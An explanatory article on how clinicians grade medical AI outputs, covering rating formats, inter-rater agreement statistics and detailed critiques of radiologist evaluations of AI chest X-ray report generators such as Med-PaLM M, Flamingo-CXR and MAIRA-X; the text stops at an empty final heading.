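# Clinician evaluation of medical AI: how experts grade model outputs, what it costs, and what it shows about safety

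## What clinicians are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

In clinician evaluation of medical AI, doctors, nurses and other health professionals, called clinician graders, score what an AI system writes about patients or for them. The output is usually free text, such as a report on a chest X-ray, a list of likely diagnoses, or an answer to a question about a drug. Most systems graded today are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast collections of it. Multimodal models also take in other kinds of data, mainly medical images. Developers and hospitals use the grades to help decide whether a system is ready for patients. How far they can trust the grades depends on what the graders were shown and whether other graders would have given the same marks.

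### Why exam scores and text matching fall short

Multiple-choice medical exams are a cheaper way to test a model than clinician review, and a developer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. But each question comes with a short list of options, one of them correct, which clinicians on a ward don't have. The format also rules out some errors that a model can make in a free-text report, such as naming the right disease but putting it in the wrong lung, or adding a second disease that the patient does not have.

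A model can also do well on image questions without seeing the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models picture questions from two medical journals, then asked the same questions with the pictures removed. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. The team then picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 37.7% on these without the pictures, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it mostly declined to answer, which is the right response when the scan is missing but scores worse than guessing in an exam. Many of these questions are on the public internet, so the models may have remembered some of them.

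*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a more extreme version of the same result. In every combination of model and benchmark it tested, adding images raised accuracy by less than the model had already reached without them. A small text-only model, trained on questions and answers with the images removed, beat all the leading multimodal systems and human radiologists on chest radiology questions held out from its training. Exam scores still have some value, since Gu and colleagues found that newer models also did better under the stricter conditions, but a high score does not establish whether the model read the image.

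The other cheap test automatically compares the model's report with one that a radiologist has already written. The oldest measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that the two texts share. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing "left" to "right" alters only one word but can redirect a patient's care, while rewording a note about a harmless calcification can alter many words without affecting care. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives the example of a report that describes an 8 cm tumour as 4 cm. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues that a single overall score makes the problem worse, because a dangerous error and a trivial one can lower it by the same amount.

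*RadEval* (2025) compared these measures with radiologists' counts of significant errors. Across all reports, ROUGE, BLEU and a related measure, BERTScore, showed no significant relation to those counts. Within a single patient's study, BLEU and BERTScore tracked the counts, so they may be useful for ranking drafts of one report but not much use for telling how bad any given report is. *CRIMSON* (2026) used 30 test cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists had judged competing reports, and every earlier measure matched the radiologists' judgments in fewer than 35% of them. The cases were deliberately subtle, so the everyday failure rate is probably lower.

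Even a better text measure would score the model's output against the radiologist's report, not the image, and assume the report is correct. If the model mentions an old rib fracture that the radiologist left out, the measure counts an error, a weakness that Corbière and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. The measure also doesn't count errors that the model and the radiologist share, such as a missed nodule. Someone has to look at the scan to settle either case.

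Invented findings are also hard to spot, because they tend to be findings that such reports normally contain. Corbière and colleagues checked 13 models that write reports on CT scans. One of them, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 57% of the studies where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of the studies where the radiologist had not. Another, Merlin, reported a past hysterectomy in 86% of the scans where the radiologist described a prostate. Anyone who knows the patient's sex can catch the hysterectomy error, but an invented atelectasis looks like an ordinary finding in a chest report.

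Missed findings are even harder for a grader to detect from the text alone. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases with imaging and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first finding. The wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt.

### How the grading is done

Graders mark outputs against a reference standard, the answer that a study treats as correct. Sharma and colleagues used the patient's documented clinical course, which showed what the illness turned out to be. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* used the decision of a tumour board, the meeting at which a hospital's specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Much of the radiology work uses the report that one radiologist signed on the day, so the standard omits anything that radiologist overlooked.

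Clinicians judge model outputs against a reference standard or their own knowledge, and studies collect these judgments in five main formats: rating scales, side-by-side preferences, error marking, rubrics and panel adjudication. Rating scales are the simplest. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had three obstetric experts score chatbot answers about recovery after childbirth from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on qualities such as correctness and safety. Ratings are quick to give and easy to average, but a score of 3 doesn't show what was wrong with the answer.

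In a blinded side-by-side preference, the grader says which of two or more outputs for the same case is better, without knowing where they came from. In a similar design, Corbière and colleagues had radiologists rank three versions of one CT report by how faithful each was to the original, without telling them how many errors the researchers had planted in each. Most people find comparing easier than scoring, but the better of two reports can still be dangerous.

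Error marking takes more work but yields more information. The same radiologists went through each report and logged every error, with its type, its line, and whether it would change the patient's management or follow-up. Across 600 readings, they logged 1,582 errors. A clinically significant error is one that could harm the patient or change a decision about care. The radiologists judged only 29% of the logged errors significant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be. Evidently, radiologists may not see an error as significant even when it was carefully planned to be. In a variant of this format, the grader corrects the draft until it is fit to sign, and the researchers count the corrections.

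A rubric is a written list of criteria. The criteria often carry points, in which case the score is the points earned divided by the points available. In ClinEdge, a senior orthopaedic surgeon marked all 224 answers pass or fail and also scored the free-text answers on a rubric with four differently weighted parts.

In panel adjudication, the fifth format, further experts settle a disagreement between graders or agree on one answer. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) acknowledges that it lacked this step. Two physicians assessed the system's X-ray reports, but the paper states that a proper reader study would still need at least two blinded radiologists, anonymised reports in random order, and adjudication rules fixed in advance. A senior radiologist would decide the split cases. Panels can also review all the grades, as in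 ClinEdge, where nineteen physicians reviewed all 224 of the surgeon's grades.

Blinding means hiding from graders whether a model or a person produced an output, or which model did. Without it, a clinician who distrusts chatbots (or admires a particular one) can let that opinion affect the grade. Zhao and colleagues used the usual method, removing model names and shuffling the order of the answers, but graders can still recognize a chatbot's answer by its length, layout and tone.

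Some studies replace the clinician with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such judge, GREEN. It receives a reference report and a candidate report and must count significant and insignificant errors in six categories: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that is not in the reference, and the omission of a comparison that is. Such judges track radiologists' error counts more closely than word-matching does, but GREEN also works only from the two reports, without the image.

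### Percentage agreement and kappa

If two clinicians grade the same outputs and disagree often, at least one of them is often wrong, and a reader has no way to know which. So studies report inter-rater agreement, a measure of how closely different graders score the same outputs. The plainest version is percentage agreement:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{outputs to which both graders give the same label}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

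Its weakness is that two graders can agree a great deal by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce, $p_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. That chance agreement, $p_e$, is the sum, over all labels, of the share of cases the first grader gives a label times the share the second grader gives it.

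Suppose two clinicians each label the same 100 answers safe or unsafe. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe, so $p_o$ is 0.92. Each also labels 4 answers unsafe that the other labels safe, so each uses "safe" 94 times and "unsafe" 6 times. If they assigned labels independently and at random at those rates, they would agree on "safe" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 and on "unsafe" with probability 0.06 × 0.06, a total of about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

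Now keep the same 8 disagreements but let half the answers be bad ones.

| | Few unsafe answers | Half the answers unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say unsafe | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first clinician says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second clinician says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe labels that the other clinician shares | 2 of 6 | 46 of 50 |

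This is why safety ratings often have a low kappa. Modern models give few answers that a clinician would call unsafe, so when clinicians agree, they are nearly always agreeing that an answer is fine, and chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

The last row of the table suggests that the kappa of 0.29 reflects real disagreement. When one clinician flags an answer as unsafe, the other agrees one time in three. That is the relevant fact for anyone who wants to know whether graders catch dangerous answers, and it is not visible in the 92% overall agreement. However, kappa rests on very few answers here. If the clinicians had agreed that two of the eight disputed answers were unsafe, one flagged by each clinician, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54.

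*The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, a study of a virtual assistant for patients recovering from surgery, shows the same instability in real data. Three reviewers agreed completely on 245 of 250 answers (98%), but Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two graders, was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.86. The interval is wide because only five answers were disputed.

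Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of answers that the graders call safe, so the estimated chance agreement shrinks when one label dominates. For the first column of the table, AC1 is 0.91. Researchers could therefore correctly report agreement on the same hundred answers as either 0.29 or 0.91 in an abstract, so readers comparing agreement across studies have to check which statistic each one used.

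Agreement on safety can be low because unsafe answers are rare or because graders disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, four clinicians graded replies that health workers in Lagos had written with and without help from a GPT model. Safety had the lowest kappa of six qualities, 0.50 with help and 0.44 without, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 for overall preference. Kappa alone does not show which cause was responsible. Even when unsafe answers are rare, kappa can stay high if graders pick out the same ones. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters reached 0.85 on the safety of 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease.

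### Scales, rankings and the ICC

Two clinicians who rate an output as safe or unsafe can only agree or disagree, but on a five-point scale they can disagree by different amounts. Ordinary kappa ignores this and treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts small differences as partial agreement. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a one-point gap on a five-point scale receives one-sixteenth of the maximum penalty.

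The intraclass correlation, or ICC, looks at where the variation in scores comes from. It is the share that reflects real differences between the outputs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between outputs}}{\text{variance between outputs} + \text{variance between graders} + \text{leftover error}}$$

By a widely used guide, ICC values below 0.50 are poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. Kappa with quadratic weights is nearly the same quantity as the ICC. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists rated 180 chatbot answers on six qualities, and the two figures matched to two decimal places on all six. A firm reference standard may improve agreement. The five experts who scored treatment advice against the tumour board's decisions reached an ICC of 0.93.

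Kendall's W measures how closely several graders agree on the ranking of outputs, regardless of the scores they gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. A harsh grader and a lenient one who rank three reports identically get a W of 1, even if they never give the same score. Kendall's tau compares two rankings at a time. Corbière and colleagues used it to measure how far pairs of radiologists agreed on which reports had more errors. Tau was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant errors. The radiologists agreed less about which errors mattered than about which were present, and safety evaluations depend on judging which errors matter.

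### When nearly every answer scores well

The ICC has a problem similar to the one kappa has with rare failures. If all the outputs are about equally good, the variance between them, which is the numerator of the ICC, is close to zero, so even small disagreements between graders make the ICC low.

This happened in the postpartum study by Zhao and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 in a hospital in Xi'an, China. The three graders each had more than 15 years of experience. They practised together on sample answers, then worked alone and blinded. In the first stage, they rated 180 answers to questions drawn from clinical guidelines. The ICC for the average of the three graders' ratings was 0.44 for correctness and 0.41 for safety, both poor.

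The narrow range of scores explains much of the low agreement. The median of the three experts' marks for correctness was exactly 4 out of 5 on all 90 of ChatGPT's answers, and DeepSeek's medians averaged 3.88, so there were few differences between answers for the graders to agree on. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the low agreement to marks bunching near the top of the scale, where experts with different grading habits disagreed over whether an answer was good or very good.

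The same experts then rated replies to 120 women who had recently given birth, and the models' scores diverged. ChatGPT averaged 4.75 on correctness and DeepSeek 3.35. The three-grader ICC rose to 0.90 on both correctness and safety, and it was 0.84 on safety for the care plans in the final stage. ICC can rise because the graded replies differ more in quality, even if the graders are no better at judging them.

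The higher figure also needs careful reading, because the calculation pooled both models' answers. The models' scores were far apart, so much of the agreement may amount to three experts consistently marking one model above the other. The pooled ICC does not show whether they would have picked out the same dangerous reply from a single model's output. The experts also gave one mark for each woman's three questions together, so two good replies could mask a serious omission in the third, as Zhao and colleagues note.

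The models ranked differently on the two sets of questions. On the guideline questions, DeepSeek scored higher for safety, 4.48 against 4.24, a statistically significant difference. On the women's own questions, ChatGPT scored higher, 4.90 against 3.35. Zhao and colleagues advise treating the guideline-stage results as exploratory for qualities on which raters agreed poorly, and that seems right.

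Scores bunched at the top of the scale can also raise the agreement statistic. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, three raters gave identical marks for scientific accuracy on all 24 answers from ChatGPT and all 24 from Gemini, and the reported ICC was 1.000. The paper attributes this to a ceiling effect. Perfect agreement on good answers is little evidence of how the raters would grade a bad one.

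An estimated ICC can fall below zero when graders differ more than the outputs do. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two blinded experts score 21 AI-written plans for a lung cancer research problem, with no patient involved. The ICC was −0.15. The experts differed from each other by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the two kinds of system differed by 0.39. Readers have reason to worry when a study declares a winner by a margin smaller than its graders' disagreement.

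### What more graders buy

The standard remedy is to hire more graders and average them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. If a single grader has an ICC of $r$, the average of $k$ graders has

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With a single-grader ICC of 0.4, averaging the scores of three graders gives an ICC of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Five graders give 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77, and ten would give 0.87, so each additional clinician raises reliability by less than the one before.

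In the diabetic kidney disease study, one grader's ICC for accuracy was 0.647. From that, the formula predicts 0.902 for the average of five graders, which matches the figure the study reports. Papers may quote the ICC for a single grader, for the panel's average, or for both, and the panel's ICC can be fairly high even when individual graders agree poorly. In the opening stage of the postpartum study, the ICC for safety was 0.41 for three experts, which corresponds to about 0.19 for one. At that level of agreement, a hospital would need 14 experts to reach 0.75.

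Averaging removes only the differences that are random from one grader to the next. Each mark can be treated as the true quality of the output, plus an error that all the graders share, plus an error specific to that grader. With more graders, the individual errors cancel out, but the shared error stays the same size. For example, five clinicians might grade a model's X-ray report against a radiologist's text, without seeing the image. If both the radiologist and the model missed a nodule, all five will pass the report, in perfect agreement. The ICC can't detect this shared error, because it can't distinguish a mistake that every grader makes about the same output from a real difference between outputs.

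### What published studies do in practice

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, August 2026) is a scoping review of 71 studies of human evaluation in health care up to July 2025. A scoping review maps how a field works without pooling its results. In 51 of the studies, all the graders were clinicians from one specialty, the arrangement most likely to make them miss the same problems. At least 22 studies relied on one or two graders.

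Little was standardized across the studies, which used scales of 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 12 points. Terms also varied in meaning. "Usefulness" was closer to relevance in one study, and closer to completeness or clarity elsewhere. Five studies did not define their criteria. Only 12 of the 71 studies assessed whether an answer could cause harm, including just 2 of the 26 on clinical uses such as diagnosis and treatment. The limitation reported most often in the studies was the subjectivity of the graders.

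Yang and colleagues did not chart how many of the 71 reported an agreement statistic, though it is the obvious check on subjectivity. In a narrower review from the same month, *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 24 studies reported a numerical measure of agreement between graders, 6 reported full blinding, and 17 used a scoring instrument created for the study. These proportions may differ in other areas of medicine.

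One response is to give every grader the same form. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a form with ten items: accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty, completeness, clear communication, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions, and avoidance of coerciveness. The grader marks each item on a four-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option, or marks it as not applicable. The grader starts at the bottom of the scale and moves up only if the output meets the conditions for the higher mark, so the worst flaw within an item sets its mark. This rule is sensible for safety, because the rest of an output cannot make up for a dangerous sentence.

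The team drew on 69 publications and 23 experts to write the form, and 15 clinicians then tried it on 200 outputs from AI systems and 50 replies on the forum Reddit by users with a "Physician" tag. The forum gives that tag to people who have sent its moderators their professional credentials, which the team did not check itself. Pairs of clinicians chose exactly the same response between 31% and 53% of the time, depending on the task. When the team merged the two favourable marks into one category and the two unfavourable marks into another, the range rose to between 59% and 80%. Cornelisse and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement was about strength of opinion. However, some of the rise is automatic because fewer categories leave fewer ways to differ, and on the least consistent task two clinicians still chose different categories about four times in ten.

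The team measured agreement mainly with Gwet's AC2, the weighted version of AC1, and got values between 0.49 and 0.80. They chose AC2 because it is less sensitive to lopsided ratings than the alternatives. That reason is defensible, but the choice means these values aren't comparable with the kappas in other papers.

The form also relies on each grader's own reference standard. OMNI instructs graders to imagine what an expert would have written before they score, and 8 of the 15 clinicians said they were only somewhat confident that they could. All 15 said they would use or recommend the tool again, 7 of them with minor changes, but all 15 were also investigators on the study. The images and videos in the trial, which received the most unfavourable marks, were health pictures and clips that the models had generated on request. None of the four tasks centred on reading a scan.

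## Radiologists grading AI chest X-ray reports: from Med-PaLM M to MAIRA-X

Only someone who can read the scan can judge whether a report on it is right, so studies of AI chest X-ray reports use radiologists as graders. Google ran two such studies in 2023, and Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic published a larger one in 2025. The first study treated the hospital's own report as correct, while graders in the later two marked errors in the human reports as well. In all three, the radiologists often disagreed, and the method of combining their judgments had a large effect on how good the AI looked.

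### The two studies of 2023

Med-PaLM M was Google's attempt at a single model for many kinds of medical data, including X-rays, skin photographs and genetic data. In *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023) tested its X-ray reports with four chest radiologists in India and 246 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. For each case, one radiologist, picked at random, ranked four unlabelled versions of the findings. The hospital radiologist had written one, and three sizes of the model had generated the others. The headline result was that the radiologists ranked the middle-sized model's version above the human one in 40.5% of cases.

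Radiologists ranked the human-written report first in 37% of cases, more often than any one version of Med-PaLM M. The three versions of Med-PaLM M together came first in the other 63%, but they would have done so 75% of the time if all four reports had been equally good. Comparing the human report with one model at a time is fairer, though less flattering to the models. Only one radiologist ranked each case, so the rankings can't show whether a second would have agreed.

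In a separate task, all four radiologists marked errors and omissions in every model report. This time they could see the hospital's report, labelled as the reference, and used it alongside their own reading of the X-ray. The middle-sized model averaged 0.25 errors and 0.12 omissions per report. In their introduction, Tu and colleagues call these errors clinically significant, but the count covers every error about the presence, location or severity of a finding, and the radiologists marked only some of them as significant.

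Tu and colleagues also describe the model's error rate as comparable to human radiologists'. They took the human rate from an earlier study, because nobody marked errors in the human reports in this one. A grader who can see the reference report may count a difference from it as an error even when the model was right.

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, dropped the assumption that the human report was correct. Their model, Flamingo-CXR, also came from Google but specialized in chest X-rays. Sixteen radiologists in India graded its reports on 304 American cases from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from hospitals in India, with two radiologists on each case. In one task, they saw the AI report and the hospital's report side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the more useful one or called them equal.

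In the other task, the radiologists corrected one report at a time without knowing whether it came from a colleague or the model. They selected each passage they disagreed with, gave a reason, said whether the error was clinically significant, and wrote a replacement. Because they did this for both kinds of report, the model's error rate can be compared with that of the human reports.

On abnormal American X-rays, the radiologists found 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per human report. On abnormal Indian X-rays, they found 0.09 per AI report and 0.11 per human report. Tanno and colleagues note that the American reports were more detailed and followed fewer templates, which made them harder for the model to learn.

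The human reports were at a disadvantage in this test. The radiologists who wrote them had the patient's history and earlier scans, but the graders saw only one frontal X-ray. A grader could therefore count a correct comment about a change since the last scan as an error.

### How "at least one of two" inflates a result

Tanno and colleagues report in their abstract that at least one of the two radiologists preferred the AI report in over 60% of cases in both datasets, but the body of the paper shows that this figure includes cases where the radiologist called the reports equal. Elsewhere they report more plainly that radiologists rated the AI report as equal or better in 43% of American cases and 60% of Indian ones.

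The gap between 43% and "over 60%" comes from the counting rule. Suppose each radiologist accepts the AI report, meaning rates it equal or better, with probability $p$, independently of the other. Both reject it with probability $(1-p)^2$, so at least one accepts it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^2$$

For $p$ = 0.43, that is 1 − 0.57 × 0.57, or 67.5%. So a model that loses most individual comparisons can still win about two-thirds of cases under this rule. The table applies several rules to the same two acceptance rates.

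| Counting rule | Each radiologist accepts the AI report 43% of the time | Each accepts it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single judgments | 43% | 60% |
| At least one of two accepts the AI report | 67.5% | 84% |
| Both accept the AI report | 18.5% | 36% |
| At least one of two prefers the human report | 81.5% | 64% |

The second and fourth rows could describe the same set of judgments. An abstract could truthfully report either that at least one radiologist accepted the AI report in 67.5% of cases or that at least one preferred the human report in 81.5%.

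Under this rule, the figure also rises as the graders disagree more. It would range from 43% if the two radiologists always agreed to 86% if they never accepted the same report. Adding graders raises it further, so that with five independent graders who each accept 43% of AI reports, at least one accepts the report in 94% of cases.

Tanno and colleagues applied the same rule to AI drafts that a radiologist had corrected. At least one of two graders accepted the corrected draft in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones, up from 63% and 54% for the uncorrected drafts of the same reports. The rise is more informative here than the level. Corrections did not always improve the prose, as some graders had replaced a whole sentence with a single word, such as "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

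*Collaboration between clinicians and vision-language models in radiology report generation* (2024), the later journal version, reports in its abstract that preferences varied widely across the panel and across clinical settings.

### How the MAIRA-X study worked

MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report. It uses the current X-rays, an earlier X-ray and report if available, and the reason for the examination. Its developers built it using Mayo's records of 3.1 million examinations of 806,000 patients. They paid particular attention to lines and tubes (the catheters, breathing tubes and drains whose position doctors check by X-ray).

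Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested MAIRA-X on 600 examinations, each of a different patient. Half matched the patient mix Mayo expected where it planned to use the model, and about four in five of these patients had no line or tube. In the other half, every patient had at least one, and the team deliberately included rare types of lines and tubes and misplaced ones.

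Six senior radiologists, with 5 to 29 years of experience after training, and three residents in their third year of training graded the reports. Each examination had two reports, the original and the AI's, and two seniors and one resident reviewed each report. The total was 3,600 reviews, an average of 400 per radiologist. The reviewers did not know which reports came from the model. Unlike the Flamingo-CXR graders, they could see earlier X-rays when these existed.

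The reviewers recorded a sentence error when they could fix the problem by changing or deleting a sentence, and an omission when the report needed a whole new sentence. Sentence errors included wrong locations, invented findings, and statements that a disease was absent when it was present. The reviewers were told not to make stylistic changes.

They then marked each error as critical or clinically insignificant. A critical error was one that the treating doctor needed to know about and that could endanger the patient or lead to mistakes in care, such as failing to mention a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). An insignificant error still needed correcting before the report was acceptable. Each report got a score of 1 if it had a critical error, 2 if it had only insignificant errors, and 3 if it was acceptable as it stood.

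### What the reviewers found

| | Original reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| No change needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence error | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Critical errors per report | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Sharma and colleagues checked the first two differences with permutation tests, which shuffle the "original" and "AI" labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. The p-value was 0.0057 for critical errors and below 0.0001 for reports needing no change, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. They still call the two critical error rates "comparable" in the abstract. The absolute gap is small, at 16 extra reports per thousand, but the AI's rate is about one and a half times the radiologists'.

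The percentages seem to be shares of reviews rather than of distinct reports, because the confidence intervals are about as wide as 1,800 reviews of each kind of report would give, and much narrower than 600 reports would give. If so, the average reviewer found a critical error in 3 of every 100 original reports. The share of reports in which at least one of three reviewers found a critical error would be higher, reaching about 9% for original reports and 14% for AI reports if no two reviewers flagged the same report. Counting a report when at least one reviewer flagged it, the rule that helped Flamingo-CXR, would therefore have made both the radiologists and MAIRA-X look worse.

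The abstract also gives the share of acceptable sentences, about 97% to 98% for both kinds of report. This figure is less useful for safety because most sentences in a chest X-ray report are routine, so one dangerous sentence barely changes the average. It also appears to leave out omissions, since a missing sentence can't be graded.

Omissions account for most of the difference between the model and the radiologists. The AI reports were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have an omission, compared with 1.3 points for sentence errors. A radiologist using the AI's draft would therefore have to check what is there and also look for what is missing, with nothing in the draft to indicate where to look.

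The model was also weak at reporting misplaced lines and tubes. Sharma and colleagues compared each report with the reviewers' corrected version using an F1 score, which falls with both missed misplacements and false alarms. In the half of the study where every patient had a line or tube, original reports scored 75 out of 100 on misplacement and AI reports scored 40. Only 8.4% of the lines and tubes in Mayo's records were misplaced, so the model had relatively few examples to learn from, even after the developers doubled their number in training. The instructions to reviewers gave a misplaced catheter as an example of a critical error, but this weakness isn't visible in the overall rate of 4.6%.

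Sharma and colleagues compare that 4.6% with 18% for Flamingo-CXR and treat the drop as a large advance, while noting that the two datasets differ. Much of the drop probably has other causes, because graders also found fewer significant errors in the human reports, with about 0.10 per report on Flamingo-CXR's abnormal American cases and 0.03 at Mayo. Radiologists are unlikely to have become three times as accurate in two years, and the cases, the graders and the information available to them differed between the studies. The ratio of AI errors to human errors within each study is a fairer comparison. It fell from about 3 for Flamingo-CXR on those cases to about 2 for MAIRA-X, a much smaller improvement, though the Mayo figures are rounded to two decimals.

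### Three radiologists, three verdicts

The three reviewers of a report often disagreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.44 for the three-level scores, and Sharma and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement. That seems generous for a panel of three. With three reviewers, W averages about 0.33 even if they score independently of one another. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers is easier to interpret, and for $m$ reviewers it is

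$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

For three reviewers and a W of 0.44, this gives 0.32 / 2, or 0.16, which is weak. (The conversion is approximate here because so many reports tied on the top score.)

The individual corrections show the disagreement more directly. Of the 671 sentences that reviewers flagged, counting omissions, 553 (about 82%) were each flagged by only one of the three reviewers. This share was slightly lower for AI reports (80%) than for original ones (85%).

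In one example from the study, the patient had a new central venous catheter, which enters through a vein in the neck and should end near the heart. According to the AI report, the tip had instead gone into the right axillary vein, near the armpit, and needed repositioning.

- The first radiologist changed "axillary" to "subclavian", called this a critical error and gave the report a 1.
- The second left the catheter sentence alone, but added that the X-ray had cut off the lower right corner of the lung and recommended another image. This radiologist recorded a clinically insignificant omission and gave a 2.
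- The third changed nothing and gave a 3.

The axillary and subclavian veins are two stretches of the same vessel, and the study classes a catheter in either one as incorrectly positioned. The AI report had already recommended moving the catheter, and the first radiologist kept that advice. The correction seems unlikely to have changed the patient's care, but the change still counts as a critical error by the model.

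The other 118 flagged sentences make agreement look higher than it was, because the team counted two reviewers as agreeing if they changed the same sentence, even if their changes differed. In another AI report, the model correctly stated where a catheter tip was. Two radiologists counted as agreeing because both changed that sentence, though one changed the location to a vein in the upper chest and the other described it as looping up into a vein in the neck. The third accepted the original sentence.

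Scores also varied with the reviewers' seniority. Residents and seniors passed about the same share of reports, but residents gave significantly more 1s and seniors more 2s. A panel with more residents would probably have reported a higher rate of critical errors for the same reports. Seniors also saw a larger gap in quality between the original and AI reports. Sharma and colleagues suggest that experience may help radiologists find the model's errors.

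### Why the senior review could only lower the error rate

Reviewers disagreed over critical errors, so the three most senior radiologists reexamined every case in which at least one reviewer had flagged one and decided by majority which errors were critical, a form of panel adjudication. After this adjudication, the share of reports free of critical errors rose from 95.3% to 96.9% for the AI reports and from 97.0% to 98.8% for the original reports.

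The panel could only lower the critical error rates, because it could clear reports that a reviewer had flagged but never looked at the unflagged ones. It therefore couldn't add critical errors that all three reviewers had missed. Such misses are likely. If each reviewer independently had a 40% chance of noticing a given error, all three would miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A panel that also reread a random sample of the unflagged reports could have estimated how many critical errors the first round missed.

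The review also increased the AI's relative disadvantage. Before the review, the critical error rates were 4.7% for the AI reports and 3.0% for the original human reports, a ratio of about 1.6. (The 4.7% comes from the 95.3% above and differs from 4.6% only by rounding.) Afterwards, the rates were 3.1% and 1.2%, a ratio of about 2.6. Both rates fell, but the human rate fell proportionally more because the senior radiologists rejected a larger share of the alleged errors in the human reports. The numbers are small, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

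Majority voting can also discard an important correction that only one reviewer makes. One original report described a moderate pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. One reviewer noticed a slight flattening at the edge of the heart and added that it raised the possibility of tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which the trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. The other two reviewers changed nothing. If the first reviewer was right, a majority vote would have removed the most important correction to that report.

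### Disagreement about risk

Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *TransXplainRRG*, built a model that writes a chest X-ray report from the image and the patient's history. They asked radiologists directly about danger to the patient, and the radiologists agreed only slightly more than half the time. One radiologist sorted 100 reports into four categories: immediate risk, such as a missed pneumothorax; long-term risk, such as a missed enlarged heart; both; or neither. This radiologist judged that 48 reports carried an immediate risk and only 34 carried no risk. Many of the problems involved lines, tubes and other devices. When the team excluded devices, the number of reports without risk rose to 50.

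A second radiologist sorted the same reports and chose the same category for 55 of them. Kappa was only 0.30, because the two would have agreed on about 35 reports by chance. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.45. The finding that about two-thirds of the reports carried some risk therefore rests largely on one radiologist's judgment.

Mondal and colleagues also used general-purpose language models to cut the reports down to their abnormal findings. The two radiologists gave the same error grade to 79% of these summaries, but kappa was only 0.10. Most summaries had no errors, so the radiologists would have agreed on about 77% by chance. Both radiologists passed every summary on safety. Kappa is undefined in that case because expected agreement is 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

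The summaries were rated 100% safe, but the first radiologist had found risk in 66 of the full reports for the same 100 cases. The rating therefore does not show that the system is safe, since a summary cannot restore a pneumothorax that the full report missed. The radiologists probably judged whether each summary kept what was in the generated report, not whether it matched the X-ray.

### Whose judgment counts

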